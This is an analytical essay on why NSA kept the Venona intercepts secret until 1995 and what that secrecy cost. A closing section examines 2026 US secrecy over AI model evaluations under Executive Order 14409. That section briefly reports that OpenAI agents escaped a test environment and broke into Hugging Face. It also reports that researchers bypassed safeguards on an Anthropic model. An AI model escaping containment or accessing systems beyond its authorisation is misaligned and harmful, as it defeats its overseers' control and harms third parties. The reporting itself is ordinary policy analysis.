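Concern for the living would have justified more deletions in 1980 than in 1995. Roosevelt died in 1962 and Goldberg in 1990, so only Levi was still alive when the releases began. Protecting privacy also caused little delay. The CIA had announced the second release for September 1995, and NSA made it public on 12 October. That release included the Roosevelt telegram, with its gaps. Crowell (1995), in *Note to DCI*, told the CIA's director that privacy issues had taken considerable energy but that the work was close to its planned schedule.

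### No date for another look

These reasons could justify withholding the worksheets, deleting some names and writing to London, but they do not explain why NSA apparently took until the 1990s to begin sorting out which material it could release. The simplest explanation for the delay is that nobody was required to start sooner.

NSA's Venona memos from 1996 are marked OADR, short for "originating agency's determination required". A document with this marking has no set declassification date, so it stays secret until someone at the agency decides to declassify it. No act of Congress set a limit either. In *Chairman's Foreword*, the preface to his commission's 1997 report, Moynihan observed that the classification system had almost no statutory basis outside atomic energy.

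NSA also left far older material classified. *Pentagon Spy Agency Bares Some Dusty Secret Papers* (Weiner 1996, *The New York Times*) reported that the agency had just declassified more than 1.3 million pages, all over fifty years old and some from before the First World War. Officials could not explain why these papers had still been secret. It is very unlikely that they believed every page contained a dangerous codebreaking method.

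Reviewing old secrets takes work, and an official who releases the wrong page may be blamed, while one who leaves a file closed risks little. In May 1995 NSA's staff warned that they would need more people to process Venona quickly. The fifth release alone ran to 2,133 pages, and reviewers had to decide name by name what to remove.

Crowell's career is further evidence that goodwill was not enough to get Venona released. In his foreword to the classified history by Benson and Phillips, he recalled that in the mid-1970s, when he worked in the division that included Venona, he believed someone had to write its history. By May 1995 he was deputy director, and he told the head of the CIA that he had followed the question of release for most of his time at NSA. Venona had stayed classified for most of the roughly twenty years he had wanted its story told.

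Officials may instead have considered the matter in the 1980s and chosen to keep Venona secret, which from outside would look much the same as neglect. That choice would also have been easier to defend while the Soviet Union existed. Neglect is therefore the most likely main cause only for the last few years of the secrecy, and one of several possible causes before that.

### From the first requests to the ceremony

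NSA eased its internal restrictions in 1993 by removing the Venona records from their special compartment, though they remained Top Secret. It is unclear whether this happened before or after the first known requests from outside.

In August 1993 Sanho Tree, of the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research centre in Washington, requested the Venona intercepts under FOIA. Arnold Beichman, of the conservative Hoover Institution at Stanford University, also asked for the files. NSA turned both men down. Although *Spycatcher* had been on sale for six years, NSA admitted only that the United States had intercepted coded Soviet messages called Venona, not that anyone had been able to read them.

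Tree appealed in November 1993, according to NSA's *FOIA Appeal* (1995), and Beichman appealed as well. The agency's lawyers and specialists now had to decide whether they could defend a total refusal. At first they thought they could. Then one NSA office pointed out that the records contained unclassified material that staff could separate from the rest. In July 1994 the staff presented the deputy director with four options:

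- uphold the refusal
- write a new document for the public
- move the records to a different declassification procedure
- release the unclassified parts under FOIA

They recommended the last of these. In September the deputy director adopted it for the translations, so NSA had decided in principle to publish them, but GCHQ still had to agree. He sent the internal history and the supporting papers to the separate procedure, and asked for a plan to handle publicity.

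The wait ended in May 1995, when John Deutch, the new director of the CIA, raised Venona with NSA's director, Admiral Michael McConnell. Crowell replied on 19 May that NSA intended to release the story "as soon as we can get all the players to agree". Crowell then decided, at Deutch's request, to process the American portions without waiting for GCHQ. On 31 May NSA told Tree that a declassification review was under way.

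The ceremony took place at CIA headquarters on 11 July, fifty-three days after Crowell's reply. Senator Moynihan handed the documents to David Hatch, NSA's historian, and the agency sent Tree copies of the same forty-nine translations, with deletions. Deutch (1995), in *DCI Speech 7/11/95*, told the audience that intelligence agencies hold secrets in trust for the American people and must release them once they no longer protect the country's freedom. He presented the release as part of a wider policy. A few weeks earlier, the government had published photographs from CORONA, a 1960s spy satellite programme.

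### What NSA released and what it kept

NSA first released forty-nine translations about Soviet espionage against the atomic bomb project. It arranged the rest mainly by the office that had sent or received the telegrams. The numbers below come from the agency's working notes, its press release and Benson's monograph, which accompanied the last batch.

| Made public | Main contents | Translations |
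|---|---|---|
| 11 July 1995 | Atomic espionage | 49 |
| 12 October 1995 | KGB in New York, 1942–43 | Over 250 |
| Early 1996 | KGB in New York and Washington, 1944–45 | 559 |
| Summer 1996 | KGB in San Francisco and Mexico City; military intelligence in New York and Washington | About 850 |
| 1 October 1996 | Offices in Europe, Latin America and Australia; diplomatic and trade telegrams | 1,358 |

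The later supplement of overlooked messages also restored some of the deleted names. Staff had removed British serial numbers from the first two batches, but later concluded that these needed no protection. They also deleted UMBRA, the codeword then in use for the most sensitive intercepts, until NSA declassified the word in August 1996.

By the end of the releases, the public had nearly all of the translations in their final form. NSA withheld the raw telegrams and the decrypts, as its staff had planned in 1994, but later declassified the internal history. Much less of the technical record is public, and Coldspur still complains that British and American agencies treat the decryption methods as highly confidential.

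### How much each cause contributed

NSA decided in September 1994 to process the Venona translations, before Moynihan's commission did its work in 1995 and 1996. Popular accounts nevertheless tend to credit Moynihan with the 1995 disclosure. History News Network, a website on which historians write for general readers, attributes it largely to his prodding and says he learned of Venona as head of the commission. If so, he learned of it too late to explain NSA's change of mind.

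Tree and Beichman contributed most to that decision. Their appeals required NSA to justify its refusal, and when the staff tried, they found they could release part of the material. A similar appeal in 1985 would probably have failed, because officials could have argued that release would benefit the Soviet Union. The end of the Cold War removed that argument, and by 1994 the agency had a deputy director who favoured release. President Clinton issued his order on classification in April 1995, too late to have prompted the decision, though it may have encouraged Deutch.

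Moynihan's pressure probably affected the release date. NSA credits him with promoting the release, and Deutch drew attention to Moynihan's presence at the ceremony. Most likely, Moynihan pressed Deutch, who then pressed NSA, although Crowell's reply of 19 May mentions only Deutch's conversation with McConnell. Deutch's part is better documented, since NSA's papers record that the agency stopped waiting for GCHQ at his request.

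The translations would probably still have come out without this intervention, perhaps within a year or so. GCHQ raised no objection to the British material it reviewed in the autumn of 1995 and cleared the Maclean messages that December. But NSA had already begun publishing by then, and GCHQ may have agreed more quickly because refusing would no longer have kept the programme secret.

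## What the silence cost, and who disputes it

The delay in publishing Venona would matter little if nobody had needed the translations. Senator Moynihan thought Americans had needed them badly since 1950, the year in which Joseph McCarthy, a Republican senator, began accusing the government of sheltering Communists. The argument he makes in *Secrecy* has four premises:

1. By 1950 the government had proof that Soviet intelligence had recruited many Americans, including officials.
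2. Moscow knew, or could guess, that the government had this proof.
3. The American public did not have it, and argued about espionage without it.
4. As a result, false accusations and false denials both flourished.

Moynihan concluded that officials had withheld something the public "desperately needed to know". According to History News Network's *Venona Ten Years Later* (2005), he suggested ten days after the first release that publishing the messages in 1950 would have convinced the American left that the espionage was real, and so prevented both the excesses of McCarthyism and the reflexive hostility to anti-communism that followed. That claim also assumes that people would have believed the messages.

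### How far the premises hold

The translations were good evidence that Soviet espionage had been extensive, but often poor evidence against a particular person. Even critics of the official account accept the general point. In *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Walter and Miriam Schneir dispute much of what historians have concluded from Venona, but they agree that the telegrams are genuine, that some wartime officials in Washington passed on information that reached Moscow, and that the American Communist Party supplied recruits.

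An FBI memorandum of 1 February 1956, which the Schneirs brought to light, shows the difficulty with individuals. Alan Belmont, the Bureau's third-ranking official, was considering whether prosecutors could use the translations in court. He warned his colleagues that the codebreakers might later revise almost anything in them. His example was a telegram of 5 May 1944. In its first, partial reading, it seemed to describe an agent called ANTENNA as a twenty-five-year-old New Yorker and Communist who had taken a course at Cooper Union, a college in the city, and had worked for the Army Signal Corps at Fort Monmouth. Another telegram gave his wife's name as Ethel.

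The FBI suspected that ANTENNA was Joseph Weichbrod, who was about the right age, had a Communist background, had attended Cooper Union, had worked at Fort Monmouth and had a wife named Ethel. But ANTENNA was Julius Rosenberg, and when analysts recovered more of the telegram, they found that it mainly described Alfred Sarant, whom ANTENNA had suggested as a recruit. If the government had published its identifications while Weichbrod was the suspect, it would have named an innocent man as a Soviet spy.

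The premise that Moscow already knew about Venona is true of the programme's existence but only partly true of its results, because the KGB had no known source inside it after Philby left in 1951.

The public did have some evidence. In July 1946 the Canadian government published an official report on Soviet espionage, based on the revelations of Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. Elizabeth Bentley and Whittaker Chambers, both former Soviet agents, testified before Congress in 1948, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. But the public had no way to tell which accusers knew something, a point Moynihan makes persuasively. Many of the people who denounced Communist conspiracy knew nothing about it, and he writes that "the character of the accusers lent credibility to the accused". The same confusion hurt Bentley. The telegrams bore out much of her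 story, but Benson and Warner note that old comrades and a former president denounced her, and that she died in 1963 without knowing the telegrams existed.

The claim that secrecy about Venona caused the false accusations is the weakest part of the argument. Secrecy may have prolonged them, but many were made too early for it to have caused them. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1946 partly by charging that Democrats had ignored Communist infiltration. Truman set up a loyalty programme for federal employees in March 1947, months before Gardner circulated his first report on the telegrams.

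The Canadian report is the closest thing to an early test of Moynihan's remedy, and the result was not encouraging. Benson and Warner write that official confirmation of the rumours reduced the public's tolerance of Communism. The issue still came up in that autumn's elections. The comparison is loose, because a Canadian report could hardly settle who had spied in the US Treasury.

Access to the evidence did not make everyone more careful, either. Victor Navasky recounts in The Nation that the historian Ellen Schrecker has proposed renaming McCarthyism "Hooverism" because J. Edgar Hoover presided over the anti-Communist campaign from behind the scenes. Hoover knew what the telegrams contained, so if Schrecker is right about his role, the campaign was not simply a product of ignorance.

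Moynihan himself saw limits to the cost. He thought the government had shown restraint compared with its mass arrests of radicals in 1919 and 1920, and that matters had settled down by the end of 1954, when the Senate censured McCarthy. He blamed the episode for ruined careers and a lasting division in American politics. The ruined careers are easy to document, but the division would be hard to trace to the secrecy of one programme.

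Secrecy also did harm inside the government. Benson and Warner report that experienced intelligence officers who had no access to Venona dismissed the spy cases of the 1940s as hysteria, and that this probably led some of them to underestimate Soviet espionage. Secrecy spared the FBI an awkward review. History News Network points out that many of the spies, including Julius Rosenberg, went on spying for years after they first came to the Bureau's attention as security risks.

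### Trials without the telegrams

The effect on the courts is easier to trace. Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, was the first person the FBI arrested on a lead from Venona. Agents matched her to the cover name SIMA in December 1948 and sent documents through her office as bait. In March 1949 they arrested her with a KGB officer and found the documents in her purse. According to Benson and Warner, Hoover, or less probably someone above him, forbade FBI witnesses to introduce the Venona translations at her trial. Robert Lamphere testified instead that she came under suspicion because of a "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap.

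Appeal courts overturned both of Coplon's convictions on procedural grounds. The telegrams might not have saved the verdicts, because they raised legal problems of their own. Belmont expected defence lawyers to object to them as hearsay. If a judge admitted them anyway, prosecutors would have to rely on codebreakers to explain the gaps, the translation and the cover names. The defence could also argue that the unread passages might clear the accused.

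The Schneirs conclude from the memorandum that the wish to hide the codebreaking from Moscow was a cover story. That goes too far, because Belmont gave that wish as one of his reasons. The FBI had two motives for keeping the telegrams out of court, and the memorandum does not show that either was a pretence.

The government never charged Theodore Hall. In 1949 or 1950 Gardner translated a 1944 telegram about Hall's recruitment. Hall had then been a nineteen-year-old physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. FBI agents questioned him in 1951, and he apparently denied doing anything illegal. The reason he was not charged, Benson and Warner think, was "probably" that the government could not have made a case without revealing the codebreaking. This is an inference, but the case of Julius Rosenberg supports it. Rosenberg's brother-in-law, David Greenglass, had confessed and implicated him,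 whereas the government seems to have had little evidence against Hall apart from the telegrams.

William Weisband, who betrayed the programme to Moscow, served only a year in prison, for ignoring a grand jury summons. An espionage trial would have required prosecutors to describe in court what he had betrayed. But the translations would not have convicted him, since they contain no definite reference to him, and Jones York could testify only about aircraft secrets from years earlier. According to *Secrecy*, the public apparently did not learn of Weisband's treason until 1990, from a book that a KGB defector co-wrote.

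Secrecy delayed the investigation of Donald Maclean. According to Moynihan, investigators had identified him by name in April 1951 but kept him under surveillance, hoping to find evidence they could use without mentioning Venona. He fled the following month. Philby was reading the same translations, so Maclean might have escaped anyway.

The Rosenbergs had the most at stake. In March 1951 a jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, along with Morton Sobell, of conspiracy to commit espionage. The government executed the couple on 19 June 1953. The jurors never saw the telegrams, which would have strengthened the case against Julius and might have weakened the case against Ethel.

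Gardner wrote a memorandum about the atomic spies on 22 August 1950, eleven days after Ethel's arrest, according to The Nation (2025). He concluded that she knew of her husband's work but, because of poor health, "did not engage in the work herself". NSA released the memorandum in response to a July 2022 request from her sons, Michael and Robert Meeropol, according to the Rosenberg Fund for Children's *Recently Released Documents*.

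Ethel Rosenberg's sons regard Gardner's memorandum as proof that the government knew their mother was not a spy. *Declassified memo from US codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg's Cold War spy case*, from ABC News, reports that historians are divided and that some contend she supported her husband's activities. Gardner was interpreting a KGB telegram, not reporting the results of an investigation, and a person can join a conspiracy without spying. His conclusion therefore matters more to her sentence than to her conviction. Moynihan considered Ethel an accomplice and her execution a harsh injustice, and he wrote that the judge had imposed the death sentence without the government requesting it. The judge might have spared her if he had read the memorandum.

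### The case for silence in 1950

Benson and Warner agree that secrecy carried "a political and social price". Anti-Communists suspected the government of leaving known spies at large, while critics of the loyalty programme suspected it of looking for scapegoats. Both groups correctly sensed that officials were holding something back. Even so, Benson and Warner find continued secrecy "not illogical". The Korean War had begun, a war with the Soviet Union seemed possible, and military leaders almost certainly thought any codebreaking advantage too valuable to give up, even one that Moscow knew about. These reasons explain why officials chose secrecy, but they don't show that publication would have done them much harm, since few of the telegrams' secrets were new to Moscow.

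Moynihan raises two more objections to his own argument. The first is that publishing the papers would have incriminated many people whom no jury had found guilty, some of them innocent. Weichbrod's case shows that this danger was real. The second is that the Communist movement would predictably have attacked the messages as "spurious and contrived". The Army had particular reason to expect disbelief because it was under political attack itself. McCarthy had accused George Marshall, its wartime chief of staff, of treason.

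According to History News Network, the FBI also feared that publication would pull it into a fight between Republicans and Democrats. That concern was about the bureau's own convenience and had little to do with national security.

Officials could have protected the innocent by publishing a summary without names. They might have announced that American codebreakers had read Soviet telegrams and found a large network of agents in wartime Washington. This would have served Moynihan's purpose of persuading sceptics that the espionage was real. But people who distrusted the government could not have checked the summary, and McCarthy's supporters would have demanded the names.

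### What publication settled after 1995

The releases of 1995 and 1996 provided a late test of the fifth premise. John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, two historians of American Communism, made the fullest case from the translations in their book *Venona: Decoding Soviet Espionage in America* (1999). In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Some Dared Call It Treason*, they conclude that the Soviet Union launched an "unrestrained espionage offensive" against the United States from 1942 to 1945. An appendix lists 349 people, some known only by cover names, whose covert relationships with Soviet intelligence they say Venona confirms.

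Navasky, a former editor of The Nation, objected that they had printed the list without qualification, so that readers would take everyone on it for a spy. He also complained that they had not called the living people on it for their side. NSA's own historians, Benson and Phillips, had been more cautious, warning readers of their classified history that a name in the telegrams was not "certain proof" of secret work for Moscow. Some of the people named were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned, and others might have been helping the FBI.

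Four of the examples below come from the Schneirs. The one about White comes from John Lowenthal, a lawyer who defended Hiss's reputation.

| Person | What the telegrams contain | What critics answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Dexter White, Treasury | Messages about JURIST, whom the FBI took to be White | A KGB officer who met him in 1941 wrote that he was never an agent |
| Laurence Duggan, State Department | Nine messages that mention him under cover names | KGB files show him wavering in the late 1930s |
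| Frank Coe, Treasury | A report that he had supplied extensive information on aid talks with Britain | He believed it was going to the American Communist Party |
| Norman Bursler, Justice Department | One message, under his real name, about information on a financier | He had no cover name |
| Walter Bernstein, journalist | One message that he had promised a report on a trip | He denied ever writing one for Soviet intelligence |

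A KGB officer's denial is weak evidence, and Duggan's doubts in the 1930s don't establish how he acted in the 1940s. The objections about Bursler and Bernstein are much stronger, because a single mention under a real name is little evidence of covert collaboration.

The Schneirs also see a risk of circular reasoning. The analysts used FBI files containing the statements of Bentley and Chambers to identify cover names. Historians who cite these identifications as independent confirmation of what Bentley said may therefore be counting the same evidence twice. The journalist Stephen Schwartz partly answered this concern in *Three Gentlemen of Venona*, where he replied to letters from Lowenthal and from Sobell. He had investigated Soviet agents inside the Trotskyist movement before he heard of Venona, and the translations agreed with his findings. This is good evidence that the decryption was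 sound, but it does not show whether the disputed names in Washington were identified correctly.

Hiss remains the most contested of these. The main evidence is a single telegram of 30 March 1945 about an agent called ALES, who had attended the Allied conference at Yalta and then gone to Moscow. Moynihan thought ALES could only be Hiss, because the other three State Department officials who made that journey were above suspicion. Navasky replied that 110 Americans had been at Yalta and that surely more than four had stopped in Moscow. He also noted that the footnote naming Hiss was written in 1969, says only "probably" and gives no reasons. The 1969 date matters less than he implies, since the FBI had matched ALES to Hiss by June 1950, though a reader cannot check from the telegram alone how it did so.

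Lowenthal (2000), in *Venona and Alger Hiss*, entirely rejects the identification of ALES as Hiss. In his letter, he explained that ALES led a group and obtained military information, while Hiss's accusers charged him with acting alone and passing State Department papers. American Heritage summarises another argument, based on a cable of 5 March 1945, which reported that ALES had gone from Yalta to Mexico City and had not yet returned. Some take this as a sign that ALES was not Hiss, but the argument depends on whether the KGB officer who wrote the cable knew where ALES was. The New Republic's *Spies* maintains that documents from Soviet archives confirm Hiss's collaboration, and Navasky acknowledges that most of the writers he criticises share this view.

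The archives have not ended the argument, partly because access to them was restricted. Allen Weinstein had privileged access to KGB files for *The Haunted Wood*, and reviewers including Schrecker criticised him for not disclosing important details about the archive. History News Network's *Did Allen Weinstein Get the Alger Hiss Story Wrong?* later accused him of suppressing evidence that did not suit him.

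Some people changed their minds. The Claremont Review of Books, which sides with Haynes and Klehr, reports that the historian Maurice Isserman accepted that the new evidence confirmed many people's guilt, but that most of his colleagues would not recant. The Wilson Quarterly's *Whitewashing Reds* suggests that Haynes and Klehr underestimated their own influence on leading left-liberal scholars. Even Navasky conceded that Julius Rosenberg may have done some low-level spying.

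Publication therefore did much to settle whether Soviet espionage had been extensive, but left several individual cases open. This supports only part of Moynihan's claim about 1950. Readers in the 1990s could compare the telegrams with material from Moscow, and nobody risked prison any longer because of a mistaken identification. Readers in 1950 would have had neither advantage, but their opinions would have been less entrenched than they were after forty-five years of argument.

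### The cost of the silence after 1980

Most of this damage had been done by 1980. The Rosenbergs had been dead for twenty-seven years, and no pending espionage trial depended on the telegrams. The remaining secrecy did much less harm, mainly to historians, the accused and their families.

Historians drew conclusions from a public record that had a large gap in it, and the government controlled what that record contained. In a passage reproduced by Middlebury College (2017), Haynes and Klehr cite an influential book whose author had found nothing in the public record that directly tied American Communists to postwar spying. The memoirs of the 1980s gave historians no documents to cite.

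People named in the telegrams lost the chance to answer. Haynes and Klehr could at least have telephoned Bernstein in the 1990s. Every year of delay left fewer people who could explain a meeting or a promised report from 1944.

The silence lasted longest for the Meeropols, who were ten and six when their parents died. The first telegrams about their father became public in 1995, but Gardner's memorandum about their mother stayed secret for more than seventy years. They used the memorandum to ask President Biden to declare her conviction and execution wrongful (Meeropol and Meeropol).

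Sobell wanted the early decryptions relating to his own case, from before the FBI began supplying names. NSA refused, saying that releasing them would expose its methods. Sobell was not a disinterested critic, since he admitted in 2008 that he had spied for Moscow. But he had asked for the right records, because they could show how much of each identification came from the telegrams and how much from FBI files.

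Many agents have never been identified. The New York Review of Books reports that slightly more than half of 349 people with cover names were still unknown when the programme closed. Charter 97's *ИИ может раскрыть имена советских шпионов, скрытые в секретных архивах США* (2026) puts the share of unidentified Americans at almost half. It describes a proposal in *National Review*, an American conservative magazine, that the government release the remaining intercepts so that independent researchers can use AI to look for the names. Nearly all of these people must now be dead. Correct identifications would help historians, but the family of someone like Weichbrod would suffer from a mistake.

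## What governments now withhold about AI test results

The National Security Agency, which kept Venona secret, now helps decide which AI models the US government treats as dangerous. President Trump gave the agency that role in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. Since then the government has classified its main tests of what AI models can do in a cyberattack. It has also stopped publishing some other test reports, though it has not classified them, and has refused to release the rules under which companies submit new models for review. These decisions rest on different legal grounds and withhold different parts of an evaluation.

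### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sixty days to set up "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework for developers to submit models to the government. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

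The director of NSA makes the determination after consulting White House officials and other agencies. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), reads it to mean that the director does both. That reading fits the rest of the section, under which developers would ask the government whether a particular model qualifies.

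Officials may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase the order does not define. A company can therefore learn how the government rated its model without its customers or competitors finding out. The order has no provision for telling the public.

Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which are organizations that the developer and the government choose together. News reports often describe this as a window before public release, but public release comes after the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long after.

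Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. The disclaimer does not change officials' powers outside that section, including export controls.

Of the five parts of an evaluation, the order clearly classifies the test material. The threshold is also classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials can share the assessments, which include the conclusion and the score, with selected outsiders. The order does not specify whether the government will announce that it has designated a model, so the public may not learn of the decision either. Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting models by risk are public. A developer in Europe can use those criteria to work out where its model falls, while an American developer has to ask.

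The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so the order gives no grounds for withholding test results on biology or chemistry. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model or make clear which organizations should carry out the technical work. The briefing also warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

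### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026). The pause was to last while agencies put the order into effect, and CAISI would keep testing models for the government's own use.

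The administration does not seem to have publicly given a reason. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part, since some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes earlier moves against the unit. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a web page section about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

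Officials stopped issuing CAISI's reports in June, for whatever reason, but did not classify them. They could resume publication without declassifying anything.

CAISI had published few of its evaluations even before the halt. It has carried out at least forty, but NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists only three reports from before June 2026 that are clearly evaluations of particular models. One covers a joint pre-deployment test with the UK AI Security Institute, done when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. The other two, from September 2025 and spring 2026, cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list may be incomplete, and a single report can cover several models. But even if CAISI had published twice as many, about 85 per cent of its evaluations would have stayed private.

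Part of the explanation is that the developers never agreed to publication. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Companies have commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model's results private, and a government that depends on their cooperation has reason to go along. The June instruction therefore deprived the public of fewer of its usual reports than the headlines suggested, but it also removed the prospect that CAISI would begin to publish more.

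Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that open findings help later researchers and developers, though he supported giving NSA a role and accepted that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. He also read the order as letting the director of NSA decide when sharing an assessment is appropriate.

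In the letter, Budd cited The Wall Street Journal as his source for the instruction, which suggests that even a senator had seen no official notice of it. As examples of useful publication, he cited CAISI's two reports on DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models, but he cited no report on an American model.

CAISI began publishing again on 17 July, three weeks after Budd wrote and thirty-eight days after the Journal's story. It is unknown whether the letter had any influence. The new report assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June as an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. CAISI later published cyber results for another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, another joint project with the British institute,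 and draft guidance on how to run tests. The list now uses the unit's new name, CAISSI.

These reports are fairly detailed. CAISI described the benchmarks and test set-up for GLM-5.2, drew partly on the developer's own results, and compared the model with earlier American and Chinese ones. NIST (2026) published a chart of overall capability with 95 per cent confidence intervals. On the chart's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so an even chance becomes a ten in eleven chance.

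For Kimi K3, CAISI gave more detail on the subject that the order treats as most sensitive. It reported that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It also reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. A chart showed in how many tasks each model reached each stage of building an attack.

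CAISI publishes some cyber scores, which shows that officials do not consider all of them too dangerous to release. The restriction applies mainly to American models, especially those not yet released. One reasonable argument for this distinction is that anyone can already download Kimi K3 and test it, so an attacker learns little from its published score. But the same argument would apply to an American model once it is on general sale.

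### Two models withdrawn in June

Ten days after signing the order, the administration acted on a finding that the public could not examine. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his company's researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Sy and Hudgins reported this for PBS NewsHour four days later. Also on 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a directive to Anthropic covering Fable 5 and the more advanced Claude Mythos 5.

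The fullest chronology is in the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing the government over its AI rules. According to the complaint, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never used this power to control access to an AI model. The restrictions concerned foreign access, but Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user of both models. Mythos 5 came back first for a limited group of organizations, which the government did not name. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned to general use on 1 July.

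The government's decision was public because users could see that the models were gone, but the evidence for it was not. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that officials had released little about what the Amazon researchers had found.

Strictly speaking, their finding was about safeguards rather than capability: a user could remove some of the model's restraints. How much this mattered depended on what Fable 5 could do without those restraints and whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic argued that other models, including some that anyone can download, could do what had alarmed Amazon. Ramkumar said that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted.

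Officials had good reason to withhold the prompts that defeated the safeguards, since anyone could have used them to get around the safeguards too. But publishing a comparison between Fable 5 and other models would have tested Anthropic's defence without revealing any prompts. Publishing the bypass's success rates on 12 June and 30 June would have shown whether the model had become safer or officials had changed their minds.

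The episode also shows that the order's disclaimer does little to restrain the government. Officials used export controls, not a licensing scheme, to take two models off the market. Protect Democracy alleges that later that month OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its newest models to customers the government had vetted.

### The unpublished testing framework

The order's sixty-day deadline for the testing framework was 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said, then added "to everyone".

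The framework should contain the terms under which test results are produced, including how long the government holds a model, what confidentiality it owes the developer, and who else gets early access. The order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements but leaves the details to the framework. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials or the developer would have to agree before a score could be published.

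Some details of the framework reached the press, including the exemption reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) after a White House meeting with technology companies on 4 August. But CBS News found the text still unpublished on 10 September. That month more than two dozen organizations, ranging from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the free-market R Street Institute, asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Semafor, which saw the letter first, quoted its statement that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process".

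On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme, along with similar records about a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than the usual twenty days because it had limited resources for the search. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order them to finish their searches by 15 September and release all non-exempt records by 30 September.

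In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Independent evaluators then began studying how to prevent a repeat. In the complaint, Protect Democracy argues that these evaluators cannot know whether the government's review looks for this kind of failure, or whether the remedies they propose duplicate or contradict federal requirements.

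The suit is narrower than some reporting implies. Protect Democracy expressly does not ask for the classified benchmarks or the coverage threshold. If it wins everything it asks for, the public will learn how the government reviews models and who takes part, but not what any model scored or how high the threshold is.

### Thirty records, all withheld

The first release came quickly. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on 15 September that the science office had produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. They revealed little more than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the correspondence. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

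On 30 October the cyber director's office answered on behalf of all four defendants. It had found thirty records, totaling sixty pages, and withheld them all in full. It also supplied a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it, so that a judge can assess the refusal. Protect Democracy had asked for such an index in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). The description of the index's contents below is based on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI litigation.

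| Records | Pages | Date | Description | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 31 July 2026 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 5 |
| 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | Emails, and one Commerce Department letter, telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model | 1, 3 and 4 |

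Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 protects certain internal advice, presidential communications and exchanges with lawyers.

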